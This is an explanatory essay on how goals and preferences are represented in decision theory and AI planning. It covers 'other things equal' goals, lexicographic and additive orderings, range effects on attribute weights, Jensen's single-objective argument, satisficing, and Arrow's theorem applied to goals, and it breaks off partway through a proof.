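Planning programs often break a goal into parts and pursue the parts separately. Doyle and colleagues showed that the parts of a combined goal need not be goals themselves. Suppose McKean's firm is deciding whether to buy a truck and whether to hire a driver. It would most like to do both, then neither, then buy a truck without hiring a driver, and last hire a driver without buying a truck. "Buy a truck and hire a driver" is a goal, because doing both is better than every alternative. Neither part is a goal by itself, because buying a truck makes things worse if the firm has no driver, and hiring a driver makes things worse if it has no truck. A program that bought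 the truck first and then couldn't find a driver would leave the firm worse off than if it had done nothing. Dividing goals into parts is often useful, and Doyle and Wellman don't advise against it, but they point out that it either risks choices that conflict with the agent's preferences or adds an unstated assumption about those preferences.

Achieving a goal can also reduce expected utility. The test compares outcomes with other things equal, but an action that achieves the goal may change those other things. Suppose the firm gives a delivery a utility of 10 if it is prompt and undamaged, 7 if it is late and undamaged, 3 if it is prompt and damaged, and 0 if it is late and damaged. Promptness is a goal, since it adds 3 to utility whether or not the parts are damaged. But suppose the only way to be prompt is to pack in a hurry, which damages half the deliveries, while careful packing makes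 every delivery late and damages none. Hurried packing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5 and careful packing has 7, so the firm should pack carefully even though it will miss its goal of promptness.

### Von Wright's logic of preference

Von Wright had already used the idea of preference with other things equal in his 1963 book on the logic of preference. He gave rules for rewriting sentences about preference until one could see whether they were consistent, rather than starting from an ordering of outcomes. His rule of *expansion* says that to prefer one thing to another is to prefer the first without the second to the second without the first. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate another rule, *amplification*, with a woman who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. Amplification requires her to have this preference whether or not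 she has her boots. She can still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without them, because those outcomes also differ in whether she has her boots.

A goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense is close to a special case of this, in which the agent compares meeting a condition with not meeting it. But von Wright didn't explain in general when two outcomes are equal in other respects, and his rules go wrong if applied mechanically. For instance, if we replace "she has her boots" with "she has her umbrella", amplification and expansion together require her to compare outcomes in which she both has the umbrella and doesn't. Doyle and Wellman argue that, without a better account of equality, von Wright's logic supports only the simplest inferences. They therefore specify which outcomes count as equivalent for each comparison. When the woman compares raincoat and umbrella, two outcomes are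 equivalent if they agree on everything except those two items.

This work contributed to *qualitative decision theory*, which tries to derive choices from statements such as "I prefer fish to meat" instead of numerical utilities and probabilities. One practical reason for this approach, according to Boutilier, is that working out someone's full ranking may take at least as many questions as there are outcomes, and 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million outcomes.

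### Objections to the "other things equal" reading

Boutilier mainly objects that the condition is very strong and probably seldom applies. A firm may want to deliver parts within 24 hours, except to customers whose accounts are past due, unless those customers are important enough. The first exception alone prevents prompt delivery from being a goal under Wellman and Doyle's definition, although most people would say the firm has that goal.

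He proposes reading goals as preferences with all else *normal*. By his definition, B is a goal given A if B holds in all the best outcomes in which A holds. A robot's owner can then say, without contradiction, that she wants coffee, that she wants tea if the urn is empty and coffee would take a while, and that she wants coffee despite the wait if it is late at night. His earlier paper, *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, gives the similar example of picking up a shipment from one wholesaler, or from another if it is a holiday.

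Boutilier's definition is more flexible, but he acknowledges that achieving a goal in his sense need not improve anything. In the best outcome, McKean's firm has both a truck and a driver, so buying a truck counts as a goal, even though a truck without a driver is worse than no truck. He can add a goal of not buying a truck when there is no driver, but this helps only if somebody knows whether there is one. The two definitions seem to suit different purposes, since Wellman and Doyle's identifies conditions that an agent can safely value in any circumstances, while Boutilier's is closer to how people give instructions.

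Another difficulty is deciding what the "other things" are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red wine is poisoned and the white is not. One reply is that the wines then differ in more than colour, so his preference doesn't apply. That reply works only if the description of the outcomes mentions poison, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Van Benthem and colleagues deal with this by giving each preference an explicit set of facts to hold constant. This makes the claim clear, but the speaker still has to choose the facts.

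It is also unclear whether people mean "other things equal" when they state a preference. *CP-nets* (2011) gives the example of a man who tells his wife that a round table is better than a square one, but doesn't mean that any round table is better than any square one. In *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, Da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009) point out that some statements do have the stronger meaning. Someone who avoids meat on principle may prefer any meal with fish to any meal with meat, whatever the dessert.

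One study tested four readings of general preferences, such as fish over meat, on 30 psychology students in Toulouse. The students ranked eight menus made up of fish or meat, red or white wine, and ice cream or cake. The researchers worked out each student's general preferences from these answers, then used each reading to turn the preferences back into a ranking of the menus. The "other things equal" reading matched the students' own rankings less well than two weaker readings, on which "fish over meat" means only that some fish menu is better than every meat menu, or that some meat menu is worse than every fish menu. This is limited evidence against the "other things equal" reading, because that reading yields only a partial ordering. The researchers had to complete it by placing each menu as high or as low as the preferences allowed, and this step may partly explain the poor match.

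*An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) identifies two things that the basic account can't express. One is that a specific preference can override a general one, as when someone usually prefers red wine but prefers white with fish. A CP-net can handle this case if the speaker states a separate preference for each dish. Tan and Pearl's *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) instead refined the meaning of such statements so that the more specific one takes priority.

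Preferences stated with other things equal can't express a trade-off. An agent can state any number of preferences about pay with hours held equal, or about hours with pay held equal, without determining whether an extra $5,000 a year makes up for five more hours of work a week. Later extensions let the agent state a trade-off rate between two attributes, but the agent still has to choose the rate.

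## From a ranking of goals to a ranking of options

People who can't put a figure on a trade-off can often say which of their goals matters most. A transport manager may not know what a day's delay costs the firm but still be sure that speed matters more than anything else. A ranking of goals gives more information than a plain list, but it doesn't by itself rank the options. The manager also needs a rule for applying it, and several reasonable rules lead to different choices.

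### One ranking, several rules

Suppose a second machinery firm has the same three ways of delivering parts as McKean's, but works in a country with bad roads and a good railway. Its trucks are fast and cheap, but they often arrive late and damage the parts. Rail is cheap and reliable and does little damage, but it is slow. The managers treat each of their four goals as a condition that an option either meets or misses. They rank speed first, with low cost, reliability and low damage tied for second.

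| Option | Speed (first) | Low cost (second) | Reliability (second) | Low damage (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trucks | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| Air freight | Met | Missed | Met | Met |
| Rail | Missed | Met | Met | Met |

Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, define the three rules that AI researchers most often use to get from ranked goals to preferences between outcomes:

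- *Best-out* judges an option only by the most important goal it misses. Trucks and air freight each miss something in second place, so they tie. Rail misses speed and comes last.
- *Discrimin* sets aside the goals on which two options agree and looks at the most important of those that remain. Trucks and air freight both beat rail, because each differs from it on speed. Between trucks and air freight, the remaining goals are all in second place. Cost favours trucks while reliability and damage favour air, so the rule leaves the two unranked.
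- *Leximin* counts the goals that each option meets in first place, and if the counts are equal, moves on to second place. Trucks and air freight both meet the goal in first place. Air freight meets two in second place and trucks meet one, so air freight wins.

The managers could also give points to each goal and score each option by adding up the points for the goals it meets. With one point per goal, which ignores the ranking, air freight and rail tie at 3 and trucks get 2. With 4 points for speed, 3 for low cost and 1 each for reliability and low damage, trucks win with 7, ahead of air freight with 6 and rail with 5.

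Any strict preference under best-out also holds under discrimin, and any strict preference under discrimin also holds under leximin. The three rules differ in how many pairs of options they leave tied or unranked. Best-out leaves so many tied that it can fail to rank an option above one that is obviously worse. Suppose a courier is fast but expensive, unreliable and rough. Air freight meets every goal that the courier meets and two more, yet best-out ties them because each misses a second-ranked goal. Discrimin and leximin both rank air freight above the courier.

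The points that favour trucks keep speed on top but give unequal weight to the three lesser goals, which share second place in the managers' ranking. If those three goals had equal points, air freight would always beat trucks, since it meets two of them and trucks meet only one. Trucks can win only if low cost gets more points than reliability and low damage together. Whether such points fit the ranking depends on whether the managers meant that the three lesser goals matter equally, or only that each matters less than speed.

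In *A Rank Based Description Language for Qualitative Preferences*, Brewka (2004) argues that no single rule is best, because people can mean different things by ranks of importance. He lets the user choose a rule for each part of a problem and then combine the results. In his example, a couple is choosing between six films. Both prefer comedies to action films and action films to tragedies. Because it is the woman's birthday, her favourite actors take priority over the man's. They treat the type of film and the cast as equally important. This leaves a comedy with the woman's favourites, Hugh Grant and Brad Pitt, and an action film that also has Nicole Kidman, one of the man's favourites. The action film has the better cast but the comedy is the better type of film, so the couple's rankings don't determine which they should see.

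Points and ranks also differ on whether lesser goals can together outweigh a greater one. With points of 4, 3, 1 and 1, rail's three lesser goals total 5, so rail beats the courier, which gets only 4 for speed. Under discrimin and leximin, the courier beats rail however many lesser goals rail meets. Coste-Marquis and colleagues describe priorities as suitable where meeting lesser goals should not make up for missing a greater one. For a short list of yes-or-no goals, points can give the same result. If speed gets 4 points and the other three goals get 1 each, those three together cannot outweigh speed, and the totals rank all options exactly as leximin does.

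All these rules treat a near miss like any other miss. If speed means arriving within 48 hours, a delivery that takes 49 hours counts the same as one that takes five days. Coste-Marquis and colleagues describe a remedy that counts how many facts would have to change for an outcome to meet the goal. This can go wrong when the parts of a goal are useful only together. The firm in the earlier example wanted to buy a truck and hire a driver. A truck without a driver is one change away from that goal and having neither is two changes away, so the measure ranks the truck without a driver higher, although the firm would rather have neither.

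### Strict priority between quantities

When goals are quantities, the usual way to apply a strict ranking is a *lexicographic* ordering. The agent compares two outcomes on the most important goal and considers the next goal only if the outcomes are exactly equal on the first. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. If delivery time comes first and cost second, the agent prefers a delivery in 24 hours for $1,000 to one in 24 hours and one minute for $40.

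Most managers would reject that. They might try to avoid it by ignoring small differences, comparing cost whenever two delivery times are less than five hours apart. But this can make their preferences circular. For example, the options might be delivery in 28 hours for $60, 24 hours for $80 or 20 hours for $100. The managers prefer 28 hours to 24, and 24 to 20, because the slower option is cheaper, but they prefer 20 to 28 because it is eight hours faster. Sorting deliveries into fixed classes, such as "within 24 hours" and "within 48 hours", avoids the circle, but a single minute then matters again at the boundary between two classes.

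A lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent it for any finite set of outcomes. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that this is no longer true when both quantities vary continuously. The proof assumes that there is such a function, *u*, and derives a contradiction:

1. For each delivery time *t* between 24 and 72 hours, compare a delivery that costs $40 with one that costs $160. The cheaper one is better, so *u*(*t*, $40) is greater than *u*(*t*, $160). Between these two numbers there is at least one fraction. Choose one and assign it to *t*.
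2. Now take any slower time *s*. Because speed comes first, even the expensive delivery at time *t* is better than the cheap delivery at time *s*, so *u*(*t*, $160) is greater than *u*(*s*, $40). The fraction assigned to *t* is therefore greater than the fraction assigned to *s*.
3. Every delivery time between 24 and 72 hours thus has a fraction of its own. But one can arrange all fractions in a numbered list, while no numbered list contains every real number between 24 and 72. There are not enough fractions to go round, so *u* cannot exist.

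This has little effect on firms that measure time in whole minutes and cost in whole cents. If no delivery costs more than $1,000, the function −(100,001 × minutes + cents) represents the ordering correctly, because one minute counts for slightly more than $1,000 and so outweighs any possible difference in cost. With continuous quantities, no trade-off rate is high enough to reproduce strict priority, because the difference in time can be arbitrarily small.

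The method of measuring utility by gambles also fails when one goal has strict priority over another. Suppose the managers always choose the option with the smallest chance of a slow delivery and consider cost only to break ties. Now they must choose between a fast, expensive delivery for certain and a gamble that gives either a fast, cheap delivery or a slow, cheap one. They will refuse the gamble if there is any chance of the slow delivery, and accept it if there is none. No probability makes them indifferent, so the method can't assign a number to the fast, expensive delivery.

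The lexicographic form does not by itself restrict what an agent can prefer. The economist Michael Mandler shows that an ordered series of yes-or-no tests, applied lexicographically, can represent any preference. For example, someone who ranks trucks above air freight and air freight above rail could first ask whether an option is something other than rail, then whether it is trucks. The restriction comes from requiring the tests to be the agent's own goals, in order of importance.

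There is nonetheless a formal argument for doing so. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, in *Operators and laws for combining preference relations*, prove that a generalised lexicographic rule is the only way to combine several preference orderings that satisfies a set of conditions similar to those Kenneth Arrow used in his theorem on group choice. Applied to goals, the conditions are roughly these:

- How the combined ordering ranks two outcomes depends only on how each goal ranks those two.
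- It doesn't depend on which outcomes they are.
- A goal on which two outcomes are equal counts as abstaining, and if all the other goals agree, the combined ordering agrees with them.
- If the ordering for each goal is transitive, so is the combined ordering.

The rule is more general than a dictionary's because it allows goals to have the same priority. Andréka and colleagues express every arrangement of priorities with two operators, which they call "but" and "on the other hand". If two goals with the same priority conflict, and no higher-priority goal decides between the outcomes, the outcomes stay unranked. For the second firm, the rule agrees with discrimin. It places trucks and air freight above rail but does not rank the two against each other.

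Counting goals fails the fourth condition when the goals are more than yes-or-no. Suppose the options rank, from best to worst, air, trucks, rail on speed; rail, air, trucks on cost; and trucks, rail, air on reliability. Air beats trucks on two of the three goals, trucks beat rail on two, and rail beats air on two, so ranking by a majority of goals produces a circle. Adding weighted scores fails the first condition, because the result depends on how much faster or cheaper an option is, not only on which option is faster or cheaper.

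Someone who thinks such differences should count has good reason to reject the first condition. It prevents the managers from distinguishing a minute's delay from a week's, even though the length of the delay is the main thing they would want to know before paying more for speed. The theorem therefore seems more useful as a guide for agents who have only rankings than as an argument against using more information when it is available.

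### Trade-off rates and the additive value function

Managers who reject strict priority accept that a large enough saving can make up for a slower delivery. A *trade-off rate* is how much of one goal an agent would give up for a stated gain in another, such as $30 per delivery to have it arrive a day earlier. The rate can vary. A firm may pay $30 to cut the wait from five days to four but only $10 to cut it from two days to one.

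Stating a rate for every pair of goals and every starting point would take a long time. Decision analysts usually summarise the rates in an *additive value function*, which scores an option *a* on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

*v*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *wₙvₙ*(*a*)

Here *v*₁(*a*) is the option's score on the first attribute and *w*₁ is that attribute's weight. Analysts typically score each attribute from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best and make the weights add up to 1. They use the term "value" rather than "utility" when the outcomes are certain.

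Scores can be combined in ways other than adding them. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, discuss someone considering a fire alarm, which would improve her safety but worsen her finances. Her overall preference, they point out, depends on how she aggregates the two utilities, for instance by averaging them or taking the minimum. Suppose she scores buying the alarm 8 for safety and 3 for finances, and going without it 4 and 5. Averaging favors the alarm, 5.5 to 4.5, but taking the minimum favors going without it, 4 to 3, so even with precise scores her choice depends on how she combines them.

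An additive function also assumes that each attribute contributes to value independently of the others. The hurried packing example met this assumption because promptness added 3 points whether or not the parts were damaged. But if the customer can't use a damaged part at all, promptness improves an undamaged delivery and makes no difference to a damaged one, so no single number for promptness fits both cases. An additive function can't represent the value of the truck and driver either. Having just one of them makes the firm worse off, so each would need a negative number, and two negative numbers can't add up to the gain from having both.

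Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give the exact conditions for additivity in their standard textbook on decisions with several goals. With three or more attributes, the main requirement is that the trade-offs between any two don't depend on the levels of the others. If the firm would pay $30 to save a day when 1 per cent of parts arrive damaged, it must also pay $30 when 10 per cent do. With only two attributes, there are no others to hold fixed, so a different condition applies. If two reductions in delivery time each exactly offset the same rise in cost, they must also offset equal rises when the cost starts from another level.

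When the assumption holds only approximately, an additive function may still be accurate enough over a limited range of options. Changing the description can also help. For example, the firm could replace the attributes "truck" and "driver" with a single attribute, "able to deliver".

### Why importance needs a range

A weight multiplies a score, and the meaning of a score depends on the ends of its scale, so a weight is not simply a degree of importance. Weights of 0.6 on cost and 0.4 on time do not necessarily mean that cost matters one and a half times as much as time. Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019), in *Judgments of importance revisited*, call it a surprisingly common assumption that a more important attribute tends to have a larger weight.

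Suppose the second firm is choosing between two annual delivery contracts. One delivers in 24 hours and costs $200,000, and the other delivers in 48 hours and costs $150,000. The managers give cost a weight of 0.6 and time a weight of 0.4. Two analysts score delivery time from 1 at 24 hours to 0 at 72 hours, so the contracts get 1 and 0.5 for time. They disagree only about the scale for cost. One thinks the plausible range is $100,000 to $200,000, and the other thinks it extends to $300,000.

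| Cost scale | Contract | Time score | Cost score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 24 hours, $200,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 48 hours, $150,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | 24 hours, $200,000 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.7** |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | 48 hours, $150,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The recommendation changes, although the contracts, the weights and the treatment of time are the same, because each scale implies a different trade-off rate between cost and time. On the narrower scale, the full weight of 0.6 covers $100,000, so saving $50,000 adds 0.3 to the total. On the wider scale, the same weight covers $200,000, so the saving adds only 0.15. Reducing delivery time by 24 hours adds 0.2 in both cases. Those 24 hours are therefore worth about $33,000 on the narrower scale and about $67,000 on the wider one. The faster contract costs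 $50,000 more, so it ranks below the cheaper contract on the narrower scale and above it on the wider one.

To keep the trade-off rate the same, the managers have to change the weights when the range changes. The wider scale covers twice as much money, so the ratio of the cost weight to the time weight should double from 0.6:0.4 to 1.2:0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 for cost and 0.25 for time. The faster contract then scores 0.625 and the slower one 0.6875, so the slower contract ranks first on both scales.

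Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate the principle with someone who is looking for a flat and thinks cutting the rent from $300 to $280 is as good as cutting the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. Suppose $20 is a tenth of the rent scale and 10 miles is half of the distance scale. Rent then needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If 10 miles were the whole distance scale, rent would need ten times the weight. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so neither ratio measures how important rent is to her.

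Another drawback of scales that run from the worst to the best option available is that an irrelevant option can change the result. With only the two contracts, the faster one scores 1 for time and 0 for cost, and the slower one scores 0 and 1. The slower contract wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now a third carrier offers to deliver in 48 hours for $300,000. Nobody would accept this offer, but it stretches the cost scale, and the faster contract's cost score rises from 0 to two thirds. Its total becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8, while the slower contract stays at 0.6, so the faster contract now wins.

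### Whether people adjust their weights

Many methods of decision analysis require people to weight attributes, so it matters whether they take the attributes' ranges into account. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, psychology students in Los Angeles weighted six attributes of five flats, and six attributes of five possible sites for a natural gas plant. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked the students to weight the attributes again. For example, the number of break-ins a year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The researchers had instructed the students to consider ranges. Twenty students produced 40 usable revisions, of which only 19 went in the right direction and one was correct. However, the revised weights selected a different option from the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

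The required changes were small, so the researchers tried a test that called for a larger one. They told 69 students about three cars that differed in weight and in fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. In the example, an experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important as weight. Then someone found a way to double every car's fuel economy, so that it ranged from 20 to 60. By the range principle, the ratio of fuel economy's importance to that of weight should rise from 2:1 to 4:1. The researchers simply asked 34 of the students whether the importance weights should change; 24 said no and five gave the right answer. They gave the others a longer explanation, which said that a change was necessary. Most of the students in this second group who gave usable answers changed the importance weights in the wrong direction.

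Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the longer explanation was confusing. The example itself may also have misled people. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons of fuel, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student who cared about the fuel bill could sensibly have reduced the weight on fuel economy. That would have conflicted with the experimenter's scores, which gave each extra mile per gallon the same value, but a student who gave a "wrong" answer had not necessarily ignored the range.

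Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) later compared two methods of measuring weights in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. In one, people state ratios of importance. In the other, the researcher infers weights from their judgments by statistical regression. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, though the bias was smaller with regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index values in the 1993 study ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler also had a mean of 0.34.

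Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), participants considered jobs with starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of holiday. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so the weight of holidays relative to salary should double.

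| Method | What participants did | Adjustment index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Assigned a weight to each attribute | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | Compared the step from worst to best on one attribute with the same step on another | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | Changed one range, for example by lowering the top salary, until the two were equally important | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when a method makes them compare gains in one attribute with gains in another. The results support him, since the method in which people judge importance alone did much worse than the other two. They also give a practical reason not to ask people how important their goals are without saying how much of each is at stake.

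Monat argues instead that people think of importance as stable, so analysts should keep the weights fixed and choose better scales. Each scale should run from a level the decision-maker would call terrible to one they would call excellent, whatever options are available. In his example, a buyer choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10, against 3 for the most expensive, although the latter is better in every other respect. Monat calculates that the cheapest car would still win if the buyer adjusted the weights with an index of 0.62. On a price scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three cars get almost the same score for price and the most expensive wins.

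Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With fixed weights and wide scales, everyone's totals ranked the cars in the order he expected. With swing weights and narrow scales, six people's totals put the cheapest car above the middle one. Monat counts this as an error, but the middle car was only slightly better in fuel economy and style and no better in performance, so somebody might reasonably prefer to save $100. He also chose cases in which narrow scales were likely to do badly.

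Wide scales prevent a hopeless offer from changing the result, but the result still depends on the choice of scales. The two analysts of the delivery contracts used the same weights, and each chose ranges they thought plausible, but they still disagreed. Monat's participants gave answers from $22,000 to $60,000 for what price would be terrible for a family car. Two people who both give price a weight of 0.4 on scales that different may have very different trade-off rates. Fixed weights are safe only if the decision-maker had those scales in mind when stating the weights, and Monat acknowledges that researchers have yet to confirm that people do.

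The managers can avoid scales by asking whether they would pay another $50,000 a year to receive parts 24 hours sooner. The answer gives a trade-off rate, which, unlike a weight, should not depend on the range of the options. In some experiments people seem to have stable trade-off rates. Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that the range usually had no effect when people rated whole options and the researchers inferred the rates from the ratings. Monat lists this among the studies in which people failed to adjust their weights, but Baron explains that theory requires stable rates in such a task. A 1994 study by Mellers and Cooke found that ranges affected the rates, for instance in trade-offs involving a flat's distance from campus.

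Baron's later work made him more doubtful that people's trade-off rates are stable. He asked 53 people how much they would pay for a CD player at a shop 30 minutes away if it cost $90 at a shop 90 minutes away. On average they valued the hour saved at about $16. When the item was a $270 television, they valued the same hour at about $29. The participants seem to have judged the extra payment partly as a proportion of the price. Questions about risk produce similar inconsistencies. In a 1995 survey by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people would pay only 20 per cent more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger one $120, each reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $25 in the first case and $10 in the second. Baron reports that he and Greene reduced this kind of insensitivity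 by asking people to name both an amount of money and an amount of the other good that they considered equal in value.

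## Whether a rational agent needs a single objective

People whose trade-off rates change with the wording of the question may hope to manage without any. The American financial economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that managers, at least, cannot. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can maximise two quantities at once unless they always rise and fall together.
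2. Where the two conflict, a manager told to maximise both has no basis for choosing between them.
3. A manager with no basis for choosing cannot act purposefully. Purposeful behaviour therefore requires "a single-valued objective function".

Jensen's main example was a manager told to increase both profit and market share. Up to a point, a larger share brings more profit. Beyond that point, the firm can win more customers only by cutting prices or spending so heavily that profit falls. Suppose a firm could charge any of five prices:

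| Price | Market share | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | $3m |
| $90 | 25% | $6m |
| $80 | 30% | $7m |
| $70 | 35% | $6m |
| $60 | 40% | $3m |

Profit is highest at $80 and market share is highest at $60, so the manager can't maximise both.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had made a similar point in their 1944 book on game theory, where they criticised the slogan "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" for requiring two things to be maximised at once. If one policy gives three units of some benefit to each of ten people and another gives nine units to each of four, the first reaches more people and the second does more good in total (36 units against 30). They compared the slogan to telling a firm to get the most revenue for the least outlay, and added that anyone who means an order of importance or a weighted average should say so.

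Jensen also claimed, separately, that the single function should be the firm's long-run market value, which includes the value of its debt as well as its shares. One can accept either claim without the other. A hospital's trustees might agree that they need a single objective function but base it on patients' health. Someone else might think that firms should maximise market value but deny that rationality requires every agent to have a single function.

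### How far the premises hold

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. If the firm's factory can supply at most 30 per cent of the market, the $80 price gives both the highest profit and the highest share, even though the two don't always move together. Two quantities are certain to share a maximum, whatever the options, only if they never rank two options in opposite ways. Few pairs of goals meet that condition, so an agent can't rely on its goals agreeing, though they may not conflict in a particular choice.

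An agent can consider several quantities while maximising only one. Profit, for example, depends on the price, the advertising budget and much else, and a firm can look for the combination that makes it largest. The firm generally can't maximise two different functions of those variables at once. Licht (2004), in *The Maximands of Corporate Governance*, mistakenly writes that even school calculus rules out maximising an expression with more than one unknown. A "single-valued" function gives one number for each outcome, but that number can depend on profit, wages, pollution and anything else the agent cares about. So even if Jensen's argument is sound, it doesn't require an agent to care about only one thing.

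Premise 2 is true of some choices and false of others. Prices of $100 and $90 both give less profit and a smaller share than $80, so a manager who wants more of both can reject them by dominance, without a trade-off rate. The instruction therefore rules out some prices, and Jensen exaggerated when he said that it leaves the manager with no objective. But he is right about the choice between $80, $70 and $60, where the instruction doesn't help because each gain in share reduces profit.

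The manager could choose among the three with a complete ordering, which need not be numerical. If one continuous quantity has strict priority and a second only breaks ties, no utility function can represent the resulting ordering, but a manager can still act on it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed for this when they mentioned an order of importance. Jensen's conclusion is therefore more plausible if it requires a single ranking of outcomes rather than a single function. Whether an agent needs even a single ranking depends on whether it has to look for the best option.

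### Aspiration levels and targets

Herbert Simon thought that people often don't need a single objective. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he described an agent who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price (the seller's *aspiration level*) and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon extended the idea to choices with several goals. Someone choosing between jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige, for example, may have no common unit for comparing them. An option is then satisfactory if it reaches the aspiration level for every goal. Simon later called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

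Suppose the directors ask for a profit of at least $5m and a market share of at least 33 per cent. Only the $70 price meets both levels, so the manager chooses it without comparing a point of market share with a million dollars of profit. Other levels are less helpful:

- If the directors ask for $5m and 25 per cent, three prices are satisfactory. A manager who starts at $100 and works downwards will stop at $90, although $80 is better on both goals.
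- If they ask for $6m and 40 per cent, no price is satisfactory. They must lower one level or the other, and to decide which, they have to consider how much profit they would give up for market share.

Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He also accepted that the agent might miss a better option. In his view, people usually don't know all their options, and finding out takes time.

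As a defender of Jensen could point out, fixed aspiration levels are themselves an objective function, one that gives satisfactory outcomes the value 1 and all others 0. But this function doesn't explain why the manager chose $90 over $80, since both have the value 1. The choice depended on the order of the search. A defender could also point out that stopping early may be the best policy once the agent counts the time and effort that searching takes. But to work out the best time to stop, the agent would have to know what further searching is likely to turn up and how to value it. A satisficing agent doesn't need to make that calculation. So an agent can choose for reasons, and in pursuit of several goals, without a full ranking of outcomes, though it may do worse on every goal than it could have done.

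*Goal programming* also uses target levels, but it allows an option to fall short of them. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson introduced the technique in 1955 to find a formula for executives' salaries. The agent sets a target for each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and chooses the option with the smallest total. Suppose the targets are a profit of $7m and a market share of 40 per cent. Each million dollars below the profit target adds 1 to the total, and each percentage point below the market-share target adds *w*.

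| Price | Profit shortfall | Share shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0m | 10 points | 10*w* |
| $70 | $1m | 5 points | 1 + 5*w* |
| $60 | $4m | 0 points | 4 |

The $80 price has the lowest total if *w* is below 0.2, the $60 price if *w* is above 0.6, and the $70 price in between. Goal programming minimises a single number rather than maximising profit or market share. The weight *w* is a trade-off rate. For example, at *w* = 0.4, a point of market share is worth $400,000 of profit. Jensen could therefore accept goal programming as an example of what he was asking for. Some versions use strict priorities instead of weights, and these give a ranking rather than a number.

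If the targets are too easy to meet, the method can select a dominated option. With targets of $6m and 25 per cent, the prices of $90, $80 and $70 all have zero shortfall, so the procedure may return $90. Analysts can prevent this by setting targets that no option fully meets, or by checking the answer for dominance afterwards.

### Arrow's theorem with goals instead of voters

It is usually easier to rank options on each goal separately than to state a trade-off rate. An agent might therefore try to build its overall ranking from these separate rankings alone. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 severely limits what it can achieve. Arrow was concerned with elections, in which a rule combines the voters' rankings of the candidates into one ranking for the group. The mathematician Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that the theorem also applies to a single person, with goals in place of voters. For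 three or more options, it considers rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings by the separate goals, and its overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every goal ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking (*unanimity*).
- The overall ranking of A and B depends only on how each goal ranks A and B (*independence*).

Arrow proved that any such rule makes one goal a dictator, meaning that whenever this goal ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. The other goals can affect how two options are ranked only when the dictator ranks them equally.

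The proof starts with the group of all the goals and repeatedly finds a smaller group that is just as powerful. A group of goals *prevails* on A over B if the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every goal in the group ranks A above B and every goal outside it ranks B above A.

1. By unanimity, the group of all the goals prevails on every pair.
2. A group that prevails on one pair gets its way on every pair. Suppose it prevails on A over B. Let its goals rank A first, B second and C third, and let all the other goals rank B above both A and C. The overall ranking puts A above B because the group prevails, and B above C by unanimity, so it must put A above C. The other goals could have ranked A and C either way. By independence, the position of B makes no difference to A and C, so the group always gets A above C. The same reasoning with other options covers the remaining pairs.
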